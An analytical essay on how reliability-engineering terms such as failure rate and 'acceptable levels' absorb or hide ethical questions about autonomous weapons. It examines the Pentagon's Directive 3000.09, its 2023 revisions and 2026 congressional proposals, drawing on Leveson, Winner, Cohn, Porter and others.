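# How reliability engineering vocabulary absorbs or hides ethical questions about autonomy

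## Reliability terms and the ethical questions about autonomous machines

Reliability engineering is the study of how often equipment fails and how to make it fail less. Armed forces and manufacturers use its vocabulary to specify what they buy and to judge when it is ready for use. They now use the same vocabulary for machines that act with little human direction, including autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such machines raise ethical questions as well as questions about performance, and the institutions that build and buy them often handle the ethical questions in engineering terms.

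Suppose a citizen asks a defence ministry whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, and the ministry replies with a safety assessment that puts the chance of an aircraft failure during a ten-hour patrol at about one in a hundred. The ministry has not answered the question, because the figure could be the same if the aircraft carried only a camera. The figure may still be correct, and anyone living under the patrol route has good reason to want it.

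In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a conference talk on the safety of military AI, Green (2023) gave "Engage or not to engage" as an example of a recommendation algorithm's output, in the same table as detecting a drone and naming its type. Green, a US Navy safety engineer speaking in a personal capacity, also listed a bad decision in fully autonomous mode among the ways a system can fail, next to wrong predictions and skewed outcomes. That entry is sensible for a safety engineer and gives a reason to look for bad decisions to shoot, but it doesn't prompt the engineer to ask whether the machine should have had the choice.

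### Reliability and failure rate

The reliability of a system is the probability that it performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. Its failure rate, written λ, is the number of failures per unit of use: per flight hour, per mile, per munition fired. The mean time between failures is the average running time from one failure to the next. If the failure rate stays constant, the mean is 1/λ, and the reliability over a time t is

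R(t) = exp(−λt)

If a working unit has the same small chance of failing in each hour, however old it is, then the same proportion of the remaining units fails every hour, and the number still working declines exponentially. With a mean of 1,000 hours between failures, λ is 0.001 per hour. For a 10-hour mission, R is exp(−0.01), or about 0.99, so a commander who sends out a hundred such aircraft should expect about one to fail. Over 1,000 hours, R drops to exp(−1), or about 0.37, so most units fail before they reach the mean, which a hasty reader might mistake for a lifespan.

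A constant failure rate suits many electronic parts after the period of early defects and before they wear out, but it suits software badly. A program with an error will generally give the same wrong output whenever the same inputs and internal state recur, so chance affects only whether those conditions occur. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT who has worked on software and safety for about forty years, makes a related criticism in a column for Communications of the ACM. She writes that most probabilistic assessments count only random hardware failures and assume that these are independent, while modern systems also contain software logic and people making difficult decisions.

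For the ethical questions, the words "specified function" matter more than the exponent. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. She concludes that where nobody has stated or assumed a requirement, there can be no failure, since any behaviour is acceptable. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed. By the same logic, a missile built to strike any radar transmitting on a given band has performed its function when it strikes one on a hospital roof.

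### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Aerospace engineers created system safety, Leveson's field, in the 1950s for the American intercontinental missile programme, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) lists the explosion of several Atlas F missiles in their silos among the signs that the field was needed. Her central claim is that safety, meaning freedom from unacceptable harm, differs from reliability, and that a system can have either without the other.

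The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999, is her example of reliable parts in an unsafe system. The landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. The onboard software interpreted those signals as touchdown, as its requirements prescribed, and shut off the descent engines, causing the probe to crash. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

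She cites fail-safe designs as examples of safety without reliability. A railway signal that turns red at every fault may often delay trains without hurting anyone. A human operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is also unreliable by definition, but operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the situation. Designers may have to trade one property for the other. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that the most effective protections against a nuclear bomb detonating accidentally also make it less likely to detonate when its owners want it to.

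Safety also depends on a system's surroundings. Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a gun, which is just as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert but less safe to fire there. Leveson also writes that virtually every accident in the hundreds of reports she has examined involved a system whose risk assessment had ruled the accident out. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accident reports cover only systems that had accidents and so cannot show how many assessments were right.

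Replacing reliability with safety takes account of harm to bystanders, but does much less to account for harm to the people a weapon is meant to kill. Leveson defines an accident as an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies this idea to autonomous weapons, using a definition of failure from the US directive on such weapons. Because these weapons exist to harm people within certain parameters, the paper counts a failure as an accident only if it harms unintended people or does harm at an unintended time or place. A killing that goes as planned is therefore neither a failure nor an accident, so a weapon could have a perfect record on both counts even if it should never have made the choice to kill.

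### The ethical questions

The most basic ethical question is whether a machine may make the decision to kill at all. Some people think it is wrong to give a machine that decision however well it performs, so for them no failure rate, even zero, is relevant. Others think it is wrong only if the machine performs worse than a soldier would, so for them the failure rate is close to central. How much an engineering answer leaves out therefore depends partly on which moral view is correct. UNIDIR describes a similar split in policy, where some academics, industry experts and campaigners want a ban or moratorium, while others regard the technology as a condition to manage.

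People also ask who is responsible for what the machine does. The term "responsibility gap" refers to the worry that nobody is, because the programmer did not pick the target, the commander did not foresee it, and punishing the machine achieves nothing.

The standard measure of risk leaves out who bears the risk and whether they consented to it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that "risk" in professional risk analysis often means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths counts as 0.01 expected deaths, whether the ten are soldiers who volunteered or villagers whom nobody asked. To account for these differences, Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes sorting the people concerned into three roles, which one person may combine: those exposed to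 the risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. The analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles. A villager under a drone's patrol route is typically exposed to the risk without having any part in the decision, and may not benefit either.

Engineers often say they do not have the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls such decisions "trans-scientific", the physicist Alvin Weinberg's word, because they involve moral and political matters. According to the paper, engineers can inform these decisions but cannot settle them.

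### Translation, absorbing and hiding

Translation here means replacing a value question with an engineering question and answering that instead. This need not be a mistake. A translation absorbs the value question if people can still raise and decide it within the engineering process, and hides it if the question is dropped but appears to have been answered.

A chemical plant, another of Leveson's examples, can illustrate how engineering terms hide an ethical question and how they absorb one. If someone asks whether the plant is acceptable to its neighbours and the owner replies that it meets its production target 99.9% of the time, the reply hides the question, because the plant could meet that target while poisoning the river. If the designers had written "do not expose bystanders to toxins" into the requirements as a constraint on how the plant may operate, an engineer could halt the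 project on the neighbours' behalf, and the process would have absorbed at least part of the question. Leveson allows that the best way to enforce a safety constraint may be not to build the system at all, and a process that leaves this option open can absorb much of the ethical question.

Four questions help to tell the two apart, whether the mechanism is a weapons test or an AI developer's report of how often its model misbehaves:

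1. What was the original question?
2. What does the process measure?
3. What does the measurement leave out?
4. Who sets the threshold that counts as good enough?

The citizen asked about the decision to kill, but the ministry measured failures per patrol, which leaves out every killing that goes as planned. The ministry has not said who, if anyone, decided that a rate of one in a hundred was acceptable.

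### Winner on risk, Cohn on strategy

People suspected that technical language could hide moral questions before the debate over autonomous weapons began. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Langdon Winner (1986) examined the effects of a change in the 1970s, when Americans began to describe environmental "hazards" and "dangers" as "risks". A hazard is something to remove, so people fill or fence a deep pit beside the path where children walk to school. But people sometimes choose to take a risk in the hope of gain, as gamblers and investors do. Anyone who agrees to discuss pollution as a risk therefore concedes, without noticing, that it must be weighed against some benefit and that the people worried about it share in that benefit. Treating pollution as a risk also delays action, because an assessor who must not be wrong will wait for better data.

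Winner's evidence is word usage, advertisements and a few cases, and the pit is an easy case because hardly anyone gains from leaving it open. He also concedes that some questions really are about risk, such as whether a dangerous organism might escape from a recombinant DNA laboratory. He did not count whether humans should take control of their own evolution among them, though it concerned the same technology, and he feared that people would carry the habits of the laboratory debate into that one. Similarly, the chance that an autonomous weapon will malfunction is a risk, but whether to let it choose targets is a different kind of question.

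*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) draws on a summer workshop on nuclear strategy that Carol Cohn attended in 1984 and the year she then spent among civilian nuclear analysts, learning to speak as they did. She found euphemisms, but her larger conclusion was that the whole system took weapons, not people, as its reference point, so blunter words would not help much. One published analysis, for example, imagined a world in which every missile carries one warhead and destroying an enemy silo takes about two. A side that struck first would use up two missiles for each one it destroyed, so the analyst concluded, "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." The country that ends up better off has just absorbed perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions. The analyst's conclusion makes sense only if "worse off" means having fewer missiles left.

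The analysts, many of whom she liked, said moral questions were separate and outside their expertise, but did not dismiss them as unimportant. Moral questions can be hidden in this way without bad faith, when work is divided so that nobody is responsible for them. Her account is one observer's view of one professional community in the 1980s, and nuclear strategists are not reliability engineers. The point about reference points applies better than the rest, because a reliability figure also has a reference point, the specification. An essay by IGCC (2025), the University of California institute that hosted an early version of the paper at a 1987 conference, revisits the paper.

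### The case for numbers

Defenders of quantification point to how officials behave when they don't have to quantify their decisions. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, the historian of science Theodore Porter (1996) considers a tax system that asks citizens to contribute their fair share. Citizens would plead hardship and look for loopholes, and if experts settled each case by judgment, the public would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power. Fixed rules are cruder than good judgment, but strangers can check whether someone has followed them. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Triple Canopy, Porter adds that people with unchecked discretion may respond to the suffering of those near them, but that such a system is especially bad for anyone whom others see as different. The people who approve autonomous weapons will seldom be near those who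 live where the weapons operate.

Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways under a comfortable system of patronage. In 1936 Congress required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could authorise it. Electric utilities and railroads, which disliked the competition, then sent representatives to the hearings and made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates. They rarely won, but the Corps found it much harder to defend its discretion. When the Corps and a rival agency both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, their methods produced contradictory results, and the fight lasted more than a decade. The embarrassment pushed the government towards uniform methods. Porter grants that officials adopted such methods partly to contain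 or bypass public debate.

A failure rate also lets outsiders check a manufacturer's claim. They can test a promise that an aircraft will average 1,000 hours between failures, but not a promise that it will be "dependable". If the true mean were 1,000 hours or less, and the failure rate constant, a fleet would complete 3,000 hours without a failure at most about one time in twenty, since exp(−3) is roughly 0.05. A failure-free record of that length is decent evidence that the manufacturer has kept the promise, and three or four failures in the first few hundred hours would be good evidence that it hasn't.

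Reliability figures also don't have to be presented as neutral. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Porter's book on the subject, observes that everyone in environmental risk assessment now knows that values and assumptions shape the calculations, and that the field is stronger for admitting it. The moral debate can be less specific than reliability engineering, where an engineer who states a failure rate must at least say which machine it applies to. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) point out that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by "autonomous weapons", and that weapons wholly beyond human control remain largely a conceptual possibility.

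Winner compared environmentalists who enter the risk debate to newcomers at a poker table where the cards are stacked. Utilities and railroads did better in disputes over dams. They had money and their own experts and, above all, they accepted that a dam should be judged by its benefits and costs. A farmer who objected to losing the valley whatever the ratio of benefits to costs could not have expressed that objection by disputing the figures.

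## How the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive defines failure

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which binds the Department of Defense but no other part of the government, including the CIA. The department issued the first version as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and the current one as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect that January. According to Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The directive defines failure in writing, so anyone can check which killings the definition covers.

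### Failure, unintended engagement and "acceptable levels"

The stated purpose of both versions of the directive is to set guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The guidelines cover autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive's glossary defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or the system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". Its list of possible causes extends beyond broken parts to human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under the phrase "intended or designed", a system can fail even when it works as designed. If a missile meets its specification by striking a radar on a hospital roof, but the commander who launched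 it did not intend to attack a hospital, the missile has failed under the directive.

The 2023 directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects "that commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The term also covers collateral damage (harm to people and property around a target) beyond the levels consistent with the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire).

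The 2012 definition of failure ended with a list of causes. In 2023 the department added a sentence to it. Minimising failure now means reducing the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), a commentary on the new text, he notes the addition and concludes that the department does not expect zero failures.

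Some such sentence was probably unavoidable, because a department that took "minimise" literally could never use its weapons. The 2012 text left this implicit. The 2023 text states the trade-off explicitly, which makes it easier for people to object to.

The department did not specify an acceptable level of unintended engagements, and the amount of testing needed depends heavily on that level. If it were one in 100, testers would need 299 engagements in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. If it were one in 1,000, they would need 2,995. Both figures assume that test engagements are independent of one another and resemble combat. Either test programme would be compatible with the directive.

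Under the 2023 directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expects this work to help answer how safe and reliable a weapon must be for approval. The assignment puts a technical office in charge of what Dulac, Marais and Leveson would call a trans-scientific decision.

The main changes of wording are these:

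| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising failure | No definition | Reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" |
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend as targets | Force "against" people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets |
| What testing and training should achieve | "Ensure" that systems function as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
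| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Who may request a waiver of senior review | Three named officials together | Any one of four named officials |
| Legal review under a waiver | Expressly kept | Not mentioned in the waiver clause |

### Which killings count as failures

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy rocket launchers, and the drone fires on a fire engine that looks similar from above. Nobody intended the crew to be a target, so under the directive this is an unintended engagement and the drone has failed, whether the cause was a poor classifier, an enemy decoy or an operator who entered the wrong coordinates. An office could not keep the strike out of its failure count by blaming the operator. Most of the testing and monitoring in the directive exists to prevent this kind of killing.

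If a drone hits a real launcher and the blast kills a family in the next house, then under the directive, the deaths are an unintended engagement only if they exceed the collateral damage allowed by the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A strike can therefore kill people nobody meant to kill without being a failure under the directive.

The definition is less clear when the weapon hits the person it was sent after but the commander was mistaken about him. Suppose a commander sees a man digging beside a road at night, concludes that he is burying a bomb, and sends a weapon after him. The man was a farmer mending an irrigation pipe. If the commander intended to kill that particular man, this was not an unintended engagement. If the commander intended to kill a bomber, the weapon killed somebody else. The definition lists "human error" among the causes of failure,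 which is some reason to count the death as a failure. But an error that causes a failure is different from the failure itself, and here the system lost no functionality and went where the commander sent it, so the wording fits better with leaving this death out. If the commander had known that the man was a farmer and wanted him dead anyway, there would be no doubt that the killing was a crime and that the weapon performed as intended.

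People who use an autonomous weapon often choose only a class of targets, and the machine picks the individual ones. The directive's 2023 text uses this to distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, for a semi-autonomous weapon. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so an operator who specifies only the model has left target selection to the machine. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the directive, since it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

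Suppose planners instruct a weapon to attack every man carrying a rifle in a district where they know herders carry rifles to guard their animals. The classifier recognises rifles without error, and the weapon kills forty herders. All forty belonged to the class the planners had chosen, so none of the deaths is an unintended engagement, and the weapon has not failed. Testers could honestly give it a perfect score, even though a classifier that missed some rifles would have spared some of the herders.

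### Judgment, law and the power to refuse

The directive might still address the decisions that its definition of failure omits. Its first policy requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. That phrase did not change in 2023, and Scharre describes it as a centrepiece of the American position in talks at the United Nations.

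Neither version defines "appropriate". A flexible standard has some justification, because a ship's crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while a commander planning an attack on people may have days. The measures listed under the requirement are more concrete: testing and training, hardware and software safeguards, and controls that trained operators can understand. Testers can find out whether an operator knows how to switch the weapon off, but no test of the controls can establish whether ten seconds in front of a screen allows enough judgment for a decision to kill. The requirement also applies to the weapon's design, which must *allow* people to exercise judgment, so a weapon can meet it even when its operators exercise very little.

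Legal review covers some of what the failure definition leaves out. Lawyers must examine whether each weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war, which forbids targeting civilians. They should stop the weapon aimed at herders if its planners describe the target class honestly. They would have less reason to stop one aimed at retreating conscripts, because the law of war generally allows attacks on enemy soldiers who have neither surrendered nor become too badly hurt to fight, even if they pose little threat at that moment. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to pick out those conscripts has no legal objection to raise.

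That person's best opportunity would be the senior review. Three officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. In 2012 the officials checked five conditions before development and six before fielding. In 2023 both numbers rose to seven, partly because the department added a condition covering its five ethical principles for AI. Another new condition, for the review before development, is that the design and the plan for using the weapon take account of risks to non-targets, though only "consistent with commander and operator intent".

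The conditions do not include whether the weapon's intended targets ought to be attacked. The officials can still refuse, and one branch of the flow chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." A substantial change to an approved weapon's "intended target sets" also requires a new review. An under secretary who thought a class of targets indefensible could say so during review and block the weapon, but the ethical question becomes part of the process only if one of the three officials raises it. The working group that advises them consists entirely of federal employees and serving members of the armed forces, and its task is to consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests". It has no seat for people who live where the weapon will operate, who are one of the groups in Hansson's ethical risk analysis.

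Autonomous weapons exempt from the review include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. Autonomous weapons are exempt only if they target materiel, the military term for equipment. The department thus requires a separate high-level decision before a machine may select people as targets. This requirement would not have followed from any measure of accuracy. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt whatever they attack.

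The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre calls the waiver an "escape clause" from the approval process and notes that a single official may now request it, where the 2012 wording required three. The 2012 text also expressly excluded legal review from the waiver. The 2023 text drops that exclusion, but this may matter little, because the waiver does not cover a separate paragraph that requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. It does not cover the section on testing either. A weapon granted a waiver would therefore still undergo testing and legal review, but the three officials who would have reviewed it could not refuse it for any other reason. The deputy secretary could still refuse the waiver, but urgency is the only condition the text sets for granting it.

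How the review works in practice is hard to judge. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet had to review any weapon in this way. It also cites a congressional research report, last updated in November 2022, according to which no weapon was known to have been through the review. An official who briefed civil society groups in January 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons.

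### What Human Rights Watch and Scharre make of the text

Human Rights Watch's most important objection is that the directive does not prohibit anything outright. The group and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School want states to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The directive permits such weapons after senior review, or without it if the deputy secretary grants a waiver. In the new passage about "never engaging targets", the department treats a weapon that never fires as an absurd extreme on a scale of risk. The group replies that never engaging might be the appropriate outcome for these weapons, a disagreement that better test results would not narrow.

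The group also fears that the new definition of an unintended engagement is narrower. Under the 2012 wording, force that damaged people or objects outside the intended target could count. The 2023 wording covers force *against* them, so a strike that wrecks civilian infrastructure and thereby harms civilians might not count. The Pentagon official who gave the briefing said the aim was to broaden the definition. The group is partly right. Both versions include excessive collateral damage, so a strike that wrecked a town's water supply could still count. But harm to the family in the house beside the rocket launcher fit the 2012 wording more clearly, because the force damaged people whom nobody intended to target. Under the 2023 wording, that harm could count only as excessive collateral damage.

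Other objections concern the department's removal of the word "control" in several places. The official explained that the word had caused confusion about how control differs from judgment. In the policy paragraph that Human Rights Watch quotes, the deleted phrase was about losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties", such as hackers, and the 2023 text still addresses interference by such parties. The objection is stronger for the review conditions, where the 2012 text mentioned "loss of control of the system" without specifying to whom, which could include a weapon that nobody controlled. The group's complaint that "will" replaced "shall" is weak because the department's style guide tells drafters not to use "shall".

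The group and Scharre agree that "sufficient confidence" is a weaker requirement than "ensure". To a statistician it is also more accurate, since no finite series of tests can ensure that a weapon will behave as anticipated. Its weakness, like that of "acceptable levels", is that somebody has to decide how much is sufficient. The directive did become slightly stricter in one respect. In 2012 reviewers had to check that a design minimised the probability *or* consequences of failures, and since 2023 they have had to check both.

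Scharre, who led work on the original directive, is more favourable to the revision. He takes the directive's aim as given and considers how well the process serves it. He welcomes the condition on risks to non-targets and the monitoring of weapons after fielding, and he concludes from the new limits on engagements that the department cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography. These measures constrain what a faulty weapon could do, but the weapon aimed at herders could satisfy all of them.

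Scharre's earlier report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (CNAS, 2016), shows how to study safety without appearing to answer the moral question. He openly set aside the legal and ethical arguments and considered what could happen if an autonomous weapon went wrong. He compared weapons by the damage they could do before a human regained control. A person who must approve each shot can stop after the first mistake, but an autonomous weapon might repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons with the same flaw might be repeating it elsewhere. This is a reason to keep people involved even for readers who see nothing wrong in principle with a machine deciding to kill. Because Scharre says what he excluded, readers won't expect him to settle that question of principle, but the directive's definition of failure includes no similar statement.

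### Putting the review into law

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 that would make the existing review process law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the base text. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

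The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but requires the department to ensure that personnel *exercise* such judgment, while the directive requires only that the design allow it. The committee also made the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record its target selection data and logic. Commanders and operators would hold "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace a provision on human authority over lethal force to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. Such a clause addresses the worry about a responsibility gap by naming who is responsible, but it leaves open whether it is fair to hold an operator responsible for a choice that the machine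 made in a fraction of a second.

The committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation has long used reports of near misses to find hazards before anyone dies, and a weapon that almost fired on a fire engine would be worth recording. But if the repository used the directive's definitions, it would not include the forty dead herders, because the weapon that killed them neither failed nor behaved in an unintended way. The records of target selection would be more useful here. An investigator could see from them that somebody had defined the target as any man with a rifle, and could find out who.

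The committee took a different approach to nuclear weapons. Its draft would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate one, the Arms Control Association reports. The ban would apply to every system, however reliable. Legislators who otherwise favour wide use of autonomous weapons were thus willing to rule out one decision altogether. Human Rights Watch wants the same kind of rule for the selection of human targets.

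In July, Democrats blocked the Senate version of the bill for an unrelated reason, their opposition to the handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). A week later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The rules on military AI were still under debate on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). Legislators had already taken an interest in the waiver a year earlier. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

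The 2023 directive was still the basis of the review when the committee wrote its draft. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the definitions should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Human Rights Watch notes that the Pentagon's own rules require it to update or cancel a directive within ten years, which for this one means by January 2033. The number of weapons that need a review may grow long before then. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and sustain unmanned systems rapidly and at scale. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operations (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

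## Turning ethical principles into testable requirements

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 orders the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the department's ethical principles for AI. The chief digital and AI officer also issues guidance on what counts as testable. Engineers cannot test a weapon for bias until somebody has decided which observations would count as bias, and the directive assigns that decision to these two officials.

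In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design. "Governable" means, among other things, that they can switch it off if it shows unintended behaviour.

The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel drawn largely from technology companies and universities, had proposed the five principles in *AI Principles* (2019), and the department changed some of the wording. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, but the department left out outcomes. The board also wanted the department to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people, but the department promised only to "minimize unintended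 bias" and did not mention harm. "Minimize" is defensible, since no training data is free of bias. Dropping "outcomes" is harder to defend, because when a system kills someone, the family will ask about the outcome.

### "Equitable" and "responsible", step by step

The directive contains no metric or pass mark for any of the principles. The first row of the table paraphrases the directive, and the other rows are invented examples of what engineers could test in a semi-autonomous drone whose classifier labels people as armed or unarmed and recommends targets to an operator.

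| Step | Equitable | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible |
| Requirement | The classifier mistakes unarmed people for armed ones about equally often in every ethnic group | A trained operator reviews every recommended target |
| Metric | Largest gap between two groups' false alarm rates | Share of deliberately planted wrong targets that operators reject |
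| Pass mark | At most one percentage point | At least 90% |

The requirement for "equitable" is narrower than the principle because it covers only the groups that someone thought to list. If a nomadic people is left off the list, testing will not reveal a gap. The principle covers only *unintended* bias, so it does not protect herders whom planners deliberately included in a target class.

Engineers can reduce the gap between groups' error rates without making anyone safer. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of unarmed people in the majority group and 6% in a minority. Engineers could narrow the gap by lowering the minority's rate, but they could also let the majority's rate rise to 5%, which would endanger more people and help nobody. A tester would prevent this by also capping every group's rate.

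A more stubborn problem is that measures of equal treatment can conflict. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of armed men and wrongly flags 2% of unarmed men in every district. In a district where 100 of 1,000 men are armed, it flags 90 armed men and 18 unarmed ones, so 83% of those it flags are armed. In a district where only 10 of 1,000 are armed, it flags 9 armed men and about 20 unarmed ones, so only 31% of those it flags are armed. A flagged man in the second district is probably unarmed, even though the false alarm rate is the same in both. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a paper on predicting reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) proved that if two groups differ in how common a trait is, an imperfect classifier cannot give them the same false alarm rate, the same rate of missed cases and the same accuracy among those it flags. Somebody must choose which kind of equality matters,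 and that is an ethical choice even if it appears in a test plan.

None of these measures reflects where the drone flies. If it patrols only the minority's villages, the minority suffers every false alarm, even if the rates are equal across groups.

The word "minimize" does not specify a pass mark, and cost will influence which one is chosen. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%, testers need 299 error-free trials for each group, the same number as for unintended engagements. Ten groups would require 2,990 trials, which gives a programme manager a reason to list fewer groups.

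"Responsible" can mean careful or answerable, and tests suit the first meaning better. Planting errors among the targets operators review would test care better than counting training certificates. Certificates would be the easiest metric, since the directive already requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained in exercising judgment, but a certified operator can still approve two hundred targets without looking at them. Airport security managers use a test similar to planted errors, inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. Operators who reject 90% of planted errors are evidently paying attention, but somebody still has to decide whether missing the other 10% is tolerable.

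Answerability has no comparable test, because no score can show whether it is fair to blame the operator who signed. Care is also harder to test with a fully autonomous weapon, because no operator reviews individual targets. Testers would have to judge the commander's decision to launch, and to score it they would first have to agree on when launching is right.

The senior officials who review new autonomous weapons do not have to see any of these scores. Before development, they verify that plans exist to ensure "consistency" with the principles. Before fielding, they verify that the use of AI will be consistent with them. They apply a stricter condition to plans for testing reliability, which must meet a "sufficient standard" that depends on how much harm an unintended engagement could do.

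### Reliability as an ethical principle

There is a case for listing reliability among ethical principles, because an army that issues an untested weapon wrongs the soldier who carries it and anyone standing nearby. Under the principle, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them throughout its life. An officer could cite this requirement to stop a unit from using a classifier in a city when it was tested in the desert.

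The principle also covers effectiveness within the defined use. If that use is to find every man with a rifle in the herders' district, a weapon that finds more armed herders scores better on this ethical principle. Because engineers measure reliability anyway, an office under pressure to show progress on ethics can report a figure it already has.

Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that the common practice of presenting reliable performance as grounds for trust confuses trust with reliance. He was responding to guidelines for "trustworthy AI" from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting something means predicting that it will perform well and acting on that prediction. The affective account requires the trusted party to be moved by goodwill towards the person who trusts it. The normative account requires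 the trusted party to have an obligation and be open to blame for breaking it. AI satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan regards as a description of reliance.

The philosopher Annette Baier illustrates the difference between relying on someone and trusting them with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his punctual walks to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Ryan's practical worry is that calling a machine trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use it, who can betray others and can be held responsible.

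People talk of trusting bridges and brakes without confusion. For a bridge, the distinction between predictable behavior and good intentions rarely matters, since its builders and users want the same thing from it. It does matter to a villager who has watched armed drones pass overhead a thousand times without firing on him. He has decent evidence that they will ignore him tomorrow, at least if nobody changes their instructions, but very little evidence about whether the people who give those instructions care what happens to him.

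### Other national routes

Britain's principles overlap with the American ones but include some of what the Pentagon cut. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence lists human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Responsibility includes accountability for outcomes. Human-centricity requires officials to assess a system's good and bad effects on people, and the ministry adds that it may be unethical not to use AI where it is appropriate.

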